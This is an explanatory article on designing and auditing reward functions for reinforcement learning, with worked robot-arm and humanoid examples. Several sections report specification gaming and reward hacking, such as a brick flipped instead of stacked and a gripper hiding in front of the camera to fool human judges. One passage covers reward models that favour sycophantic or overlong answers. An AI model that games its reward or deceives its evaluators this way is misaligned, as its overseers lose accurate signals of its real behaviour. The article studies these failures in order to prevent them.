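# Writing and auditing reward functions: how human intent becomes a number a program can compute

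## What a reward function does and how it leaves things out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a second piece of code called the reward function scores what happened, and the training process adjusts the program to raise the scores. Engineers use this method to train robot controllers, game players and language models. Someone has to decide what earns a score, which means turning an intention (usually a sentence, or just a picture in somebody's head) into arithmetic on quantities the machine can measure.

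Picking up a cube and holding it at a target height for two seconds is a small task, but it is enough to show most of what goes wrong with reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for writing reward functions automatically, uses it to define its terms.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a simulated robot arm makes ten decisions a second. At each step, its controller receives the *state*, which consists of the joint angles and speeds, the position of the cube, and how far the gripper is open. The controller then outputs an *action*, a command to the motors. The rule that picks an action for each state is the *policy*, usually a neural network. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function outputs a number, $r_t$, for step $t$. One attempt from start to finish is a *rollout*. Here a rollout ends once the cube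 has stayed up for two consecutive seconds or after fifty steps, whichever comes first.

Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the *return*, the sum over the whole rollout:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

$T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$, rewards count the same at every step. Below 1, later rewards count for less, and their value shrinks faster than most people would guess. Knox calculates in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that, when steps last a tenth of a second, a reward loses nine tenths of its value in 2.19 seconds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and in 22.9 seconds at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the arm takes half a second to grip the cube and then holds it for two seconds, a reward on the last step of the hold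 keeps about 8% of its value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 79% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is part of the task because it can change which policy is best. In a small example from Knox, the agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 one step later. The best policy takes the 1 if $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and waits if it is above.

Rollouts vary because starting positions vary and policies often act partly at random. Training is therefore meant to raise the average return, or *expected return*, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$.

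### The wish, the metric and the reward

The designer of the cube task wants the cube in the air and steady. Presumably the designer also wants the cube undamaged and the arm not to thrash about, but nobody writes down these last two wishes.

To judge a finished policy, the designer needs a countable measure, called the *task metric*. *A Bird's-Eye View* defines it as the share of attempts that end in a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts score 0.8. The reward used in training is separate from this metric. For the cube, the paper defines that reward as a sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding.

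A metric can fail to capture what people want, just as a reward can. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on training agents for a racing game, points out that a metric can be as hard to write as a reward, since success may be too vague or too complicated to put in numbers. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a simulated care robot that scored well on the benchmark's own measure of scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

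Why not simply train on the metric? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took up that question and set out what later authors call the reward design problem. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View* it reads:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces when it trains in environment $M$ on reward $R$. $F$ is the task metric, which Singh and colleagues call fitness. The formula selects the reward whose trained policy scores best on the task metric, on average, and does not require $R$ to resemble $F$. The 2009 version scores the agent's whole history of learning, including its mistakes, rather than the finished policy.

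Singh and colleagues showed that the best reward function sometimes differs from the measure of success. They put a simulated creature in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each step on which the creature was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it included a small penalty for thirst that was not in the fitness function. Rewarding only the events that raised fitness, with zero for everything else, did very badly.

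With unlimited experience, the learning algorithm in that experiment would have learned the value of water from the food reward alone, but within one lifetime it did better when quenched thirst was rewarded too. The added reward had to be about the right size. Some reward functions valued quenched thirst so highly that the creature drank but ate too seldom.

This is the legitimate reason for the reward to differ from the metric. It also means the designer cannot tell whether a reward is good just by checking whether it looks like the goal.

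### A tie and a reversal

A simple reward for the cube gives 1 point for every step on which the cube is more than ten centimetres above the table and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Here are five invented rollouts.

| Rollout | Return | Task metric | Designer's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hold: grips gently, holds for 2 seconds | 20 | 1 | 1st |
| Crushing hold: the same, but the gripper dents the cube | 20 | 1 | 2nd |
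| Short hold: holds for 1 second, puts the cube back | 10 | 0 | 3rd |
| Idle: never touches the cube | 0 | 0 | 4th |
| Double drop: holds for 1.9 seconds, drops the cube, picks it up, holds for another 1.9 seconds, drops it again | 38 | 0 | 5th |

The steady hold and the crushing hold both score 20, although the designer would rank them differently. A reward with ties like this is *under-specified*. Since the reward doesn't favour the steady hold, other factors determine which hold the policy learns, such as which one it finds first. It may well learn the crushing hold, because the cube slips less when squeezed hard.

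The double drop is a worse case. The designer ranks it last, but it scores almost twice as high as the steady hold. A reward is *misspecified* when it scores a behaviour above one the designer prefers. The cause is easy to miss in the code. Completing the hold ends the rollout, so no more reward can accumulate, and letting go at 1.9 seconds and starting again yields a higher total.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the reversal into a formal definition. Two reward functions, one true and one proxy (a measurable stand-in), are *hackable* if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists with

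$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen creates ties without reversing any of the owner's preferences. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse one, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Leaving rooms out is safe in this example only if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room that remains.

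That reassurance holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may act at random, any two reward functions that rank policies differently will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the functions gives every policy the same score. The cube example shows why. Crushing a cube and holding it gently earn the same reward, which looks harmless. But a policy that crushes every cube has an expected return of 20, while one that holds gently nine times in ten and does nothing the tenth time averages 18. The reward function therefore ranks the crushing policy higher, though an owner of fragile cubes would prefer the other.

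A reward function can also rank single rollouts correctly but rank policies wrongly, because policies are compared by their average return. Knox imagines a driving reward that correctly ranks a successful trip (10) above staying parked (0), and staying parked above a crash (−50). A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 4, so it scores higher than staying parked, even though Knox's human stakeholder would rather stay parked.

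### Where the information goes missing

Some of what the designer wants never enters the reward function. The ten-centimetre reward doesn't measure grip force, so changing its weights or discount factor can't make it distinguish a held cube from a crushed one. Published rewards use similar stand-ins. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, the documentation for a simulated arm, describes a lifting term that gives a reward when the cube is more than 4 centimetres up and the hand is within 5 centimetres of it. These distances stand in for "the robot has grasped the cube and lifted it", but a cube wedged against the outside of a finger could also meet both conditions.

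Summing rewards over time loses more information. The return doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, so lifting the cube for twenty steps in a row scores the same as four separate lifts of five steps, though only the unbroken lift is a two-second hold. In Knox's driving example, each number looks sensible by itself. A car gets +1 for each of four stretches of progress and then −1 for crashing, a total of +3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. The designer presumably meant the −1 as a punishment, and it is one for that step, but the earlier progress outweighs it. In the cube task, a designer can reward an unbroken hold by adding a count of consecutive steps to the state and making the reward depend on that count.

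The last loss of information comes from adding different terms together. Suppose the designer does install a force sensor and subtracts 0.2 for every step of hard squeezing. A crushing hold of two seconds now earns 20 − 4 = 16. A gentle hold that slips after 1.6 seconds also earns 16, so the total doesn't show whether the cube was damaged or the task failed.

Every set of weights fixes an exchange rate between the reward terms, even if no one chose it deliberately. MotrixLab gives the approach term a weight of 1.5 and the lifting term a weight of 30, so holding the hand right at the cube for twenty steps earns as much reward as lifting the cube for one step.

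### Reward hacking

Researchers use the terms *reward hacking* and *specification gaming* when a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it was difficult, so the arm flipped it over, which put its bottom face on top.

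A learning algorithm usually hacks a reward without breaking into anything. It is designed to find behaviour with a high return, and it did so in the Lego task. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, not the algorithm. They add that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole that a strong one finds, so upgrading the learner can turn good results into bad ones even when the reward code stays the same.

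Researchers disagree about how to formally define a hackable reward. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, almost every practical reward is hackable, because the reward only has to rank one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach those policies. The definition is a useful warning, but it does little to distinguish one practical reward from another.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a base policy, some existing way of behaving, and requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Hacking then means that the policy that maximises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares this definition with the previous one and classes it as less strict. This definition is closer to what an engineer means by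 "training made it worse", but applying it still requires a way to measure the true reward, which the engineer lacked to begin with.

### Why not reward success alone?

There is an obvious repair for the double drop. Pay 1 point on the step that completes a two-second hold, and nothing at any other time. The double drop now earns 0 and the steady hold earns 1. (The crushing hold also earns 1; nobody has measured the force yet.)

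This is a *sparse* reward, one that comes only on rare events. An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Suppose, generously, that it grips and lifts the cube in one attempt out of a hundred, and then has a 50% chance of keeping its grip at each of the next twenty steps. It will succeed about once in a hundred million attempts. Until then, every rollout returns 0, including those that nearly succeed, so the reward gives the training process no differences to learn from, even though it accurately states the task metric.

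Real simulators use success conditions much like this one. ManiSkill's source code for *pick_cube* counts the task as done when the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of the goal and the robot is nearly still, and it allows the robot fifty steps.

A *dense* reward is nonzero at most steps, so a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score. A typical example is MotrixLab's approach term, $1.5 \times (1 - \tanh(d/0.1))$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from hand to cube. It gives about 0.05 per step at 20 centimetres and about 0.8 at 5 centimetres, so even a poor policy has a direction to improve in. Adding terms to speed up learning, rather than to state the goal, is called *shaping*.

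Some simulators let users choose between a sparse and a shaped reward. In robosuite, a library of simulated robot tasks, the sparse reward for the door-opening task is 1 when the door is open. The shaped reward also includes up to 0.25 based on how close the arm is to the handle. This makes it easier to learn from, but it also rewards a robot for staying near the handle without opening the door.

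## Writing down the intention and choosing terms a program can compute

To get a robot to open a door, a designer might reward it for staying near the handle. Substitutes like this are often sensible, but if nobody writes down what the reward was meant to achieve, it is hard to tell whether the trained robot has learned to open the door or only to stay near the handle.

### From a sentence to a list of measurements

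A designer can guard against this by writing down the intention before writing any code. The work goes in this order:

1. State the intention in one sentence, in ordinary words.
2. List what must happen, what must not happen, and what everyone would assume without saying it.
3. Fix the task metric, which will decide whether a finished policy is any good.
4. For each item, find the sensor, simulator variable or log that could measure it, and note how often it gives a reading.
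5. For each item, choose a measurable proxy or record the item as unmeasured.

The designer chooses the metric before the reward terms, because choosing it afterward makes it tempting to judge the policy by whatever the reward already measures.

Unspoken assumptions are the hardest part of the list. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers seldom make false assumptions explicitly, and that most are details they never considered. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Imagining the laziest behaviour that would still satisfy the sentence as written can reveal some of these gaps.

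It also helps to ask why each item matters. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) centres on this question in a procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so the underlying objective is to minimise time. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic instead could take an empty road that adds an hour to the trip.

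Shi and Knox then replace each objective with a quantity that someone can measure. Trip time becomes seconds, cost becomes dollars, and passenger discomfort becomes a satisfaction score. For "minimise collisions" they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These proxies can fail to match the objective, because a car that brushes a cyclist at walking pace barely slows down, while a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child produces a large peak.

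They also suggest what to do when a proxy is missing or poor:

- If nothing measurable corresponds to the objective, split it into more concrete parts.
- If the quantity exists but not during training, measure something that causes it. A simulator may have no sound, for instance, but it does have the speed at which a foot meets the floor.
- If a policy could game the proxy, use several, chosen so that satisfying all of them at once requires roughly the intended behaviour.

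Measuring causes can also shorten the list. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which variables cause which. A variable counts as covered if the designer measures it directly or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything of interest. If the graph shows that only landing force and motor torque damage a robot's knee, measuring those two makes a damage sensor unnecessary. But if the graph omits a cause, such as the knee hitting a table leg, those measurements can miss the damage.

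### A specification sheet for crossing a room

*Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained policy that walked the humanoid robot Digit over more than four miles of hiking trails without using vision. Digit is about 1.6 metres tall and weighs about 45 kilograms. The policy's inputs are sensor readings of the robot's own body and the robot's recent actions. It issues commands 50 times a second, and a simpler motor controller turns them into joint torques 2,000 times a second.

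The sheet below is an invented example, thresholds included, for training a similar robot in simulation.

*Intention:* Walk to the far side of the room without falling, damaging yourself or hitting anyone.

The task metric is the share of 256 test crossings in which the robot stops within half a metre of the far mark in 30 seconds or less, without falling or touching a dummy or the furniture.

| Item | Possible source and frequency | What the program computes | Status |
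|---|---|---|---|
| **Must happen** | | | |
| Reach the far side | Simulator position, 50 times a second | Distance to the mark | Measured |
| Arrive in reasonable time | Clock, every step | 30-second limit | Measured |
| Stop on arrival | Body speed, 50 times a second | Speed below 0.1 m/s for one second | Measured |
| **Must not happen** | | | |
| Fall | Torso height and tilt, 50 times a second | Torso below 0.8 m or tilted past 45° | Approximated |
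| Overload a joint | Motor torque, 2,000 times a second | Highest torque since the last command | Approximated |
| Wear out gears | Workshop inspection, every few weeks | Nothing | Left out |
| Hit a person | Simulated contacts, every physics step | Contact force on standing dummies | Approximated |
| **Assumed unsaid** | | | |
| Walk, rather than crawl or slide | Contacts between body and floor, every step | Any floor contact except by the feet | Approximated |
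| Leave the furniture in place | Object positions, start and end | Any piece moved more than 5 cm | Measured |
| Keep the noise down | Microphone, absent from the simulator | Foot speed at touchdown | Approximated |
| Give way to someone crossing | Camera, which this robot lacks | Nothing | Left out |
| Avoid frightening people | Interviews after a trial | Nothing | Left out |

Calling a quantity "measured" means only that it is available where training happens. The simulator provides the robot's exact position, but a real room would need a tracking system to get it.

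Sampling frequency matters most for torque. A program that reads torque once per policy step, every 20 milliseconds, can miss a sharp spike between readings. The motor controller takes 40 readings in that time, so the program should keep the highest.

No weight on the penalty for hitting people can teach the robot to steer around someone it cannot detect. Radosavovic and colleagues note that a blind controller meeting a curb must either step over it by luck or discover it by bumping into it, and this robot has the same problem with a person standing in the room. The penalty might still teach it to move slowly or keep its arms in. If the dummies always stood in the same spots, the policy might learn to avoid those spots, and the test results would look excellent. The designer has to add a sensor or keep people out of the room.

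The metric needs similar scrutiny. In their simulated terrain tests, Radosavovic and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot reached the goal in the time allowed. That definition counts a steady crossing the same as a staggering one that succeeded by luck. They therefore also measured how far the robot drifted from its commanded path, how much mechanical energy it used to walk, and how much the timing of its strides varied. The stride measure comes from clinical research, where uneven strides can predict falls.

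### Why engineers choose the computable term

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward available in many practical tasks as sparse, delayed, coarse or an imperfect proxy for the objective. Engineers usually have a decent reason for accepting such a reward, most often that success happens too rarely for an agent to learn from it alone.

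In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues gave a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They trained ten agents under each condition. With a reward of 1 for each step in which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, the agents did not learn the task at all.

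Popov and colleagues then added rewards for intermediate stages. At each step, an agent received a reaching reward of 0.125 when its fingers were near the brick and a lifting reward of 0.25 when the brick was more than 3 centimetres above the table. With the lifting reward alone, agents slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reaching reward helped them learn to grasp faster, but they still didn't stack. They solved the full task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

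The same paper also contains a strong alternative to intermediate rewards. Popov and colleagues kept the success-only reward but started each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some attempts began with the brick almost in place. All the agents then learned to stack reliably within a million steps, which is less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. However, this method requires an existing controller that works or a person who can demonstrate the task.

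Intermediate rewards also caused failures during the design work. Some agents gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others did not stack because they would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the published version, holding the brick for all 150 steps could earn at most 75, while policies that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. Stacking therefore earned more overall, but an agent had to get through a brief drop in reward to reach it.

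Missing sensors are another reason to accept a substitute. A simulator provides the positions of both bricks, but Popov and colleagues point out that a real robot would need extra equipment to locate them. A proxy based on sensors the robot already has can save that expense and still work outside the laboratory. But a quantity may matter even when the robot has no sensor for it, so sometimes it is better to buy the sensor. In the simulator, the test for "stacked" took three coordinate comparisons and a rotation. Popov and colleagues suggest that a contact sensor on the lower brick could replace that test on a real robot.

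Designers keep some terms because they take one line of code. The test for grasping was whether the brick's height exceeded a threshold. This test takes little compute, even when run ten million times, and anyone can read and dispute it. But it is correct only if nothing except a grasp can raise the brick that high.

The flipped Lego brick came from a height measurement of this kind. In the original paper, Popov and colleagues say the agent flipped the brick because the *grasping* reward used the wrong reference point on it. Turning a brick over raises its underside by the brick's full height while its centre hardly moves, so a poorly placed point could make a flip look like a lift. Krakovna and colleagues describe the problem more broadly, as a failure to define stacking.

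The original account should take precedence, and it calls for a different repair. In that account, height was part of a test for grasping, so the designer needs to choose a better reference point. If height had stood for stacking, the designer would have needed the longer definition that Krakovna and colleagues give, in which the brick's top face is above its bottom face and the bottom face is aligned with the top of the other brick.

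Even the finished stacking test checks where the first brick is relative to the second, but not which way up it is or whether the gripper has let go. An upside-down brick might pass, depending on the tolerances. These omissions may be fine in an experiment on learning algorithms, but the specification for a robot in a toy factory should cover both.

Engineers also take terms from benchmarks. This makes their results comparable with other people's, and earlier users may already have found the worst faults. But the benchmark's purpose may differ from theirs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted people to judge simulated robots from video. The standard tasks penalised large motor torques, which viewers can't see, so the researchers removed those penalties.

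Christiano and colleagues found another part of the specification outside the reward function. In the standard tasks, an attempt ends when certain measurements leave a set range, for example when the robot falls over. That rule gives the learner information about the task even if the reward has no term for falling. They replaced it with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Anyone who borrows an environment should copy its stopping rules onto the specification sheet along with its reward terms.

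### The backflip, written and learned

Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid writing the reward at all. In their method a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give higher totals to the clips people prefer, and the agent trains on the predictor's output. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for an observation $o$ and action $a$, the model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

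$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The full method also allows for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. It trains several predictors and mostly shows people the pairs on which those predictors disagree.

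One test was to make a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, do backflips. The paper says it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviours by hand, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, prints one in six lines of Python. In symbols it is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05v),$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $p$ is the power the motors put into the joints and $v$ is backward speed. Because rotation multiplies everything else, a robot that jumps high without turning earns nothing.

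| | Written reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Two hours | Less than one hour |
| Human judgements | No clip comparisons | About 900 comparisons |
| Result | Backflips, "a lot less elegant" in OpenAI's view | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

The formula has no term for landing upright. A robot that lands badly will find it harder to spin again, which indirectly reduces its reward, but two landings that allow the next flip equally well earn the same. The formula can also give positive reward for a *forward* roll. This happens if the motors work so hard against the motion of the joints that $p$ becomes negative enough to make the whole bracket negative. OpenAI does not report any robot doing this.

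The learned backflip took less human time and looked better, at least to the people who made it, but one backflip is limited evidence. Those same people supplied the 900 judgements, so the test doesn't show how quickly a stranger could teach the task. The hour of judging also leaves out the work of building the reward-learning system, and an engineer with a single task might not save enough time to make up for it. OpenAI compared only one written formula with one learned reward, so a better formula might have done as well.

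In their wider experiments, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task and came close to the results of training on the benchmark's own reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 human comparisons, the agent still couldn't finish the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

Learning a reward from human judgements still required writing down the intention. The contractors who judged the robots' behaviour in most of the tasks worked from written instructions. For the Hopper, they were to put movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they were to put standing upright first, and their judgements trained it better than simulated judgements based on the benchmark's reward. That reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus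 was less useful, so some of the gain seems to have come from better instructions.

### Choosing between writing, comparing and demonstrating

The first decision in a new task is therefore where the reward should come from, and much of that decision follows from the specification sheet.

A written reward suits things that a program can measure and the designer can define, such as distance, time limits, and anything a person can't see in a video. For example, if the people comparing video clips can't see torque, more comparisons won't protect a gearbox, so a designer who cares about the gearbox has to write a torque term.

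Comparisons suit behaviour that people recognise more easily than they can describe, such as a graceful backflip or a walk that doesn't alarm anyone. They require human attention throughout training. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put the requirement at several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips and say that real applications will need fewer. Money was not the main obstacle even in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements for an Atari game took about \$36 of labour at the US minimum wage, against about \$25 of computing.

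Demonstrations help when someone can perform the task. A program can copy the demonstrated behaviour directly, or infer a reward that would explain it, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Christiano and colleagues note that people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a body with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. A person cannot physically demonstrate a one-legged robot's backflip, for example, but a video may be enough. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used one demonstration video and human ratings to teach that backflip, with 350 human annotations in all.

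For the robot crossing a room, a mixture of written terms and human comparisons seems best. The designer can write the terms for distance, time and torque, then ask people to compare clips for an alarming gait and, if the simulation includes people, for whether the robot crowds them. The designer can also start with a written reward and use comparisons to correct its mistakes, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does.

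### What learned rewards get wrong

A learned reward is still a proxy, because it predicts what judges would prefer given what they could see. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the judges approved. OpenAI fixed the problem by improving the judges' view, adding thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

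The predictor can also fail in situations the judges never saw. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops and reaches unfamiliar situations. If the predictor overestimates the reward there, the agent learns to seek those situations out.

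The same weakness appears in language models trained on human preferences, where the predictor, usually called a *reward model*, scores written answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the gap between how accurately a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on answers from a newly trained policy. If longer answers tended to win in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. The policy can then write answers longer than any the judges compared, and at those lengths a longer answer may no longer be a better one.

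*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) collects earlier findings that reward models give high scores to formatting and *sycophantic* answers, as well as to length. Sycophantic answers agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The paper tries to separate the features that make an answer good from those that merely accompany good answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats these errors as shortcuts and trains the reward model to keep its scores steady when the shortcut features change. In the paper's own tests, this improved the model's judgements on unfamiliar data.

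These are also substitutions, like a height threshold that stands in for a grasp, but no engineer chose them, so they are harder to find. A colleague can read the line that checks for 3 centimetres and ask what else might lift a brick. A reward model that gives long answers higher scores has no such line, so the designer has to suspect this bias and test for it, for example by padding a good answer with empty sentences and checking whether its score rises.

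## Worked example: turning "walk forward" into the velocity of the centre of mass

In simulation, engineers often turn the simple instruction "walk forward" into a single measurement, the speed at which the robot's *centre of mass* travels in a chosen direction. The centre of mass is the average position of the body's parts, weighted by their masses. The calculation takes only a few lines, so a reader can see where each part of the instruction is lost.

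### From a moving body to a number

Take an invented humanoid with three parts, a 30-kilogram trunk and two 10-kilogram legs. The $x$ axis points forward across the room, $y$ points left and $z$ points up. If part $i$ has mass $m_i$ and position $p_i$, the centre of mass is

$$c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, p_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

In one time step of 0.015 seconds, the trunk moves forward 2 centimetres, the left leg swings forward 6 centimetres and the right leg stays put. The centre of mass moves forward by (30 × 2 + 10 × 6 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 2.4 centimetres.

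Dividing the change in position by the length of the time step gives a velocity:

$$v_t = \frac{c_{t+1} - c_t}{\Delta t}$$

Moving forward 2.4 centimetres in 0.015 seconds is a speed of 1.6 m/s. If the body also sways left at 0.2 m/s and sinks at 0.1 m/s, its velocity is $v = (1.6,\ 0.2,\ -0.1)$ m/s.

The program still has to pick out the forward part of the velocity. It does this by taking the *dot product* of the velocity with $d$, an arrow of length 1 that points in the desired direction. To compute the dot product, it multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If $d = (1, 0, 0)$, which points along the $x$ axis, the dot product is 1.6. If the designer wanted the robot to walk toward the left-hand corner of the room, with $d = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, the same motion would score 0.96 + 0.16 = 1.12.

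A weight $w$ then turns metres per second into points:

$$r_t = w\,(v_t \cdot d)$$

With $w = 1.25$, this step earns 2 points.

Some programs average velocities instead of positions. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* multiplies each part's velocity by its mass, adds up the results and divides by the total mass. Since the masses don't change, this describes the same motion.

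| Calculation | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Average the positions | One moving point | Limbs, posture, which way the robot faces |
| Take the change per time step | A velocity in three dimensions | Where the robot is, and how it moved between readings |
| Take the dot product with $d$ | Speed in one direction | Sideways and vertical motion |
| Multiply by $w$ | Points | The unit, so speed can now trade against any other term |

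The reward doesn't depend on contact with the ground, so a robot moving at 1.6 m/s earns the same 2 points whether it walks, slides on its stomach, or is carried across the room.

Averaging can also register progress when the robot isn't going anywhere. If a 50-kilogram robot stands still and swings its two arms, which together weigh 4 kilograms, forward at 5 m/s, its centre of mass briefly moves at 0.4 m/s. It eventually has to bring the arms back, and the formula then deducts as many points as the forward motion earned.

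### The full reward for a simulated humanoid

Gymnasium's *Humanoid* documents a widely available test task built around this term. Gymnasium is an open-source library of simulated tasks, and the humanoid has 13 body parts and 17 motor commands. Its stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. In the current version, Humanoid-v5, which also corrects some coding errors in earlier versions, the reward at each step is

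$$r = \text{alive bonus} + \text{forward reward} - \text{control cost} - \text{contact cost}.$$

| Term | Default value |
|---|---|
| Alive bonus | 5, while the torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high |
| Forward reward | 1.25 × velocity of the centre of mass along $x$, in m/s |
| Control cost | 0.1 × the sum of the squared motor commands |
| Contact cost | 5 × 10⁻⁷ × the sum of the squared contact forces, capped at 10 |

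Each step lasts 0.015 seconds. A rollout ends when the torso leaves its height range or after 1,000 steps, which is 15 seconds.

The control cost is at most 0.1 × 17 × 0.16 = 0.272 per step, because each of the 17 motor commands is limited to between −0.4 and 0.4. Moving forward at 0.22 m/s earns enough reward to offset that. The contact cost can be larger if the robot hits the floor hard, but the alive bonus and the forward reward are enough to compare the three simple behaviours below, which leave out both costs and discounting.

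| Behaviour | Steps | Distance | Alive bonus | Forward reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | 0 m | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Walks at 2 m/s | 1,000 | 30 m | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Sprints at 6 m/s, falls at step 300 | 300 | 27 m | 1,500 | 2,250 | 3,750 |

The sprinter covers 27 metres in 4.5 seconds and still scores less than a robot that never moves. It would have to stay up for 400 steps to match the standing robot and 600 to match the walker. That ranking is probably right if the designer has a real robot that breaks when it falls, but it's clearly wrong for a contest over distance.

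The alive bonus gives the robot about 333 points for each second it stays upright, as much as it would earn for four metres of progress. A beginner that stumbles forward at 1 m/s and falls after 100 steps earns 625 points, so it has a lot to gain from learning to stand first. Training may then stop improving, because a robot that stands perfectly already gets two thirds of the walker's score, and its first attempts at walking will probably make it fall.

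### Why the route and the gait do not matter

The forward rewards add up in a way that isn't obvious from the reward at a single step. If $x_t$ is the forward position of the centre of mass at step $t$, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} 1.25\,\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.015} \;=\; \frac{1.25}{0.015}\,(x_T - x_0) \;\approx\; 83.3\,(x_T - x_0).$$

Every position between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The forward terms therefore add up to about 83.3 points for each metre between the starting line and the robot's final position. For 30 metres, the total is 2,500 points, as in the table.

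A robot that zigzags for 45 metres and finishes 30 metres ahead also earns 2,500. So does one that first wanders 5 metres backward, and one that hops sideways the whole way. The two costs can separate these robots a little, but the control cost can take away at most 272 points in a full rollout. (With a discount factor below 1, the positions no longer cancel exactly, and a metre gained early counts for more than a metre gained late. The same cancellation is the basis of potential-based shaping, a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best.)

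This insensitivity is an advantage if the designer only wants the robot to get somewhere. Nobody has to specify how to place a foot, and training can find a gait that suits the body. But the velocity term doesn't require walking, so anything that favours walking over other ways of moving has to come from the other reward terms and the stopping rule.

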